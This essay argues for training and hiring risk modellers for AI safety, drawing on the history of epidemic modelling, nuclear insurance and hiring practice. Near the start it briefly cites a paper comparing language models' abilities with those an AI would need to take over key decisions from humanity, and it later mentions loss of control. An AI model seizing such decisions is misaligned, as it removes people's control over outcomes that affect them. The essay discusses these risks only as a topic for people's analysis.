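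Decision analysts have begun to study AI without leaving their own profession. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI* (Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues) introduces 14 papers from a special issue of *Risk Analysis*. One, by Baum, compares the abilities of current language models with those an AI system would need to take over key decisions from humanity. Another simulates how AI-driven cyberattacks would affect world trade. Most of the rest concern narrower uses of AI, or the use of AI in risk analysis itself. The profession therefore has people with the right skills, but only a few of them work on catastrophes.

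In the same issue, Paté-Cornell asks whether an AI system's recommendations match the decision maker's attitude to risk. Decision analysts are trained to establish that person's preferences early on. When analysing the release of an AI model, they would find that the company, the regulator and the people who might be harmed have different preferences, and that no single client can decide whose should apply.

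### How epidemic modelling built its workforce

Epidemic modellers know how to represent feedback, delay and changes in behaviour. They are also used to correcting their models quickly. If each case infects 1.5 others, cases grow 7.6-fold in five rounds of infection, so a modeller who started with the wrong figure will soon see the error in the case counts. But nobody publishes weekly counts of AI misuse, and criminals, unlike viruses, look for ways round safeguards.

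The history of infectious disease modelling may be as useful to AI safety as the modellers' skills. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Models of Infectious Disease Agent Study (MIDAS) to develop models for officials and health workers as well as researchers. *The Model Repository of the Models of Infectious Disease Agent Study* describes seven research groups that shared a central group for data and software. The NIH's Fogarty International Center ran another programme, RAPIDD, with the Department of Homeland Security.

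The acknowledgements in *Studies needed to address public health challenges of the 2009 H1N1 influenza* show how close these modellers were to government. Both programmes funded them, and one worked for the UK's Health Protection Agency and sat on the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies.

Elsewhere, good models had little effect because officials didn't use them. *Ten years of Pan-InfORM* recounts that before the 2003 SARS epidemic, Canadian modellers mostly did theoretical work with little input from the people who might have used it. SARS created demand for practical models, but explaining the results to officials remained difficult, so the Pan-InfORM network held workshops on public health problems every two years.

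The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention created its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics only during the Covid-19 pandemic, long after MIDAS began. The center gave the agency a dedicated team of forecasters, whereas MIDAS had mainly supported outside researchers. Many poorer countries had too few modellers during the pandemic. According to *Framework to guide the use of mathematical modelling in evidence-based policy decision-making*, they relied on foreign modellers who may not have understood local conditions.

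Training more modellers doesn't solve the problem of officials distrusting models. *Designing, Implementing and Optimising a Capacity‑Building Model for Infectious Disease Modelling* (Tripathy, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-month certificate course that began in India in 2024. It lists officials' distrust as a separate barrier from the shortage of modellers. Other programmes therefore train the people who use models too. *Evidence-based Decision Making* (Ofori, Dankwa and colleagues, 2024) describes one that taught public health professionals in East Africa by having them do modelling work themselves. *A call to action* describes three Fogarty research grants that also trained six people from Kenya and Uganda in modelling and let staff from health ministries spend time with US and European experts.

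A malaria-modelling course for university teachers suggests a way to increase the number of supervisors. *Building contextually-relevant training programs for scientific development* reports that one member of the first group returned to teach the second, then directed a course at home. Two members of the second group also returned as instructors, and another directed a course in French. The organisers of such programmes usually write the reports on them, and they count the people they trained more often than the decisions that improved.

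AI safety could copy several of these arrangements at modest cost. Long-term grants could support a few modelling groups that share a collection of incident data and working models. Government AI institutes could host modellers for a year and send their own staff to modelling groups in return. Fellowships could pay their best modelling graduates to teach the next cohort.

### Why experienced modellers may not come

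Most of the entry routes described earlier suit people at the start of their careers. A catastrophe modeller with 15 years' experience has little reason to give up a permanent job for a ten-week fellowship that may not lead to another job. They may also miss suitable vacancies, because the main AI safety job board has no tag for risk modelling.

In a small set of interviews about operations and management jobs, people at AI safety organisations said they hired mainly through personal connections. They found experience from outside the field hard to judge, and some may have mistaken a lack of background knowledge for a lack of commitment. Several thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, and described one outsider who did so and was soon very effective. Another thought research managers needed a research background. Modellers probably fall between these cases,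 because they can start on the calculations at once but need longer to learn what a test of an AI model measures.

One interviewee argued that anybody willing to apply at the field's salaries had already shown commitment. If so, the salaries also deter capable people who care about AI risk but have families to support. Much of the field also depends on donations, so recruits risk losing their posts when a grant ends. A secondment, in which an insurer or engineering firm lends a modeller for a year and keeps their job open, would remove much of that risk.

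Employers could also write more specific advertisements. An actuary can tell very little from the title "AI risk researcher". Employers could instead describe the job as estimating losses if a widely used AI model failed at many companies at once, name the official who will use the estimate, and ask for experience with rare, correlated losses. They could offer three paid months to learn about AI, and test applicants by asking them to find the errors in a model.

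Bates's experience with the charity evaluator GiveWell suggests that advertisements alone may not be enough. Bates, who writes as Froolow, found that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model was sound but had design weaknesses that anyone with a few years' experience in the drug industry could have pointed out. GiveWell had published nearly everything, yet nobody had done so. Bates wondered whether there were too few quantitative people, whether they expected nobody to listen, or whether they feared that criticism would lose them work. Paying outsiders to review published models, as the AI 2027 team did after the fact, would help with the last two problems.

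### Who should learn what

An organisation that needs a risk model can train its AI researchers in modelling, hire modellers and teach them about AI, or put AI researchers and modellers in one team. No published study compares these arrangements.

AI researchers can program and know how their systems behave. This matters most for loss of control, where the steps leading to harm are in dispute. But they need supervised practice in modelling, and supervisors are scarce. Experienced modellers have had that practice, so they can contribute sooner where the way harm occurs is already familiar, as with fraud or ransomware. Their knowledge of AI will go out of date within months unless someone keeps it current.

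In a mixed team, not everyone has to learn every skill. The nuclear industry offers a good precedent. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects power plants regularly, and adjusts its premiums based on what the engineers find.

Mixed teams can still make mistakes when one person uses another's results. Suppose an AI researcher reports that a model completes a hacking task in 40 per cent of runs, and the modeller enters 40 per cent as the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker can try ten times without being noticed, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99 per cent. Neither person has made an error within their own field, so to catch the mistake the team needs a written definition of every parameter and at least one person who knows enough of both fields to question it.

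For the next few years, mixed teams look like the best choice for most organisations, because they use skills that already exist. They would also train people in both fields as a by-product.

SaferAI has begun working with government AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations develop their own risk modelling. This could spread practical knowledge quickly. But if companies and regulators all learn from one group, they may share its assumptions, and a regulator might miss what a company's model leaves out. Institutes should therefore also hire people who learned modelling elsewhere.

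### Should demand come first?

There is a good case for creating posts before training people to fill them. Trout describes how insurers largely refused to cover early nuclear power plants, and how affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After governments intervened to make insurers offer cover, the insurers put serious effort into modelling the risks. Similarly, epidemic modellers in Canada turned to practical questions only in response to SARS. If nobody has to act on AI risk models, people who learn to build them will probably end up doing something else.

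Trout proposes creating demand for modellers by requiring the leading AI developers to insure against specified catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers own. An insurer that stood to lose billions would have a strong reason to employ good modellers. However, Trout's employer might gain from a larger insurance market.

However, a requirement to model risks produces poor models if nobody can judge them. The EU's Code of Practice already demands state-of-the-art risk modelling, but the AI Office has not publicly set a standard for it and needs skilled people to do so. Canada could also respond to SARS partly because it already had modellers who could redirect their work. If jobs for AI risk modellers were created only after a comparable AI disaster, serious harm would already have occurred.

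There is a good case for starting small in both training and hiring, because there would be few posts for risk modellers. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to at most about 15 companies. If each of these, the AI Office, and ten other institutes and insurers employed five risk modellers, there would be 130 posts. More than 2,000 people are expected to complete AI safety fellowships this year, so a training programme on that scale would produce far more modellers than there were posts. Funders could instead pay for a few dozen posts now, each tied to a decision that a company or agency has to make, and fill many of them with experienced people from other professions.
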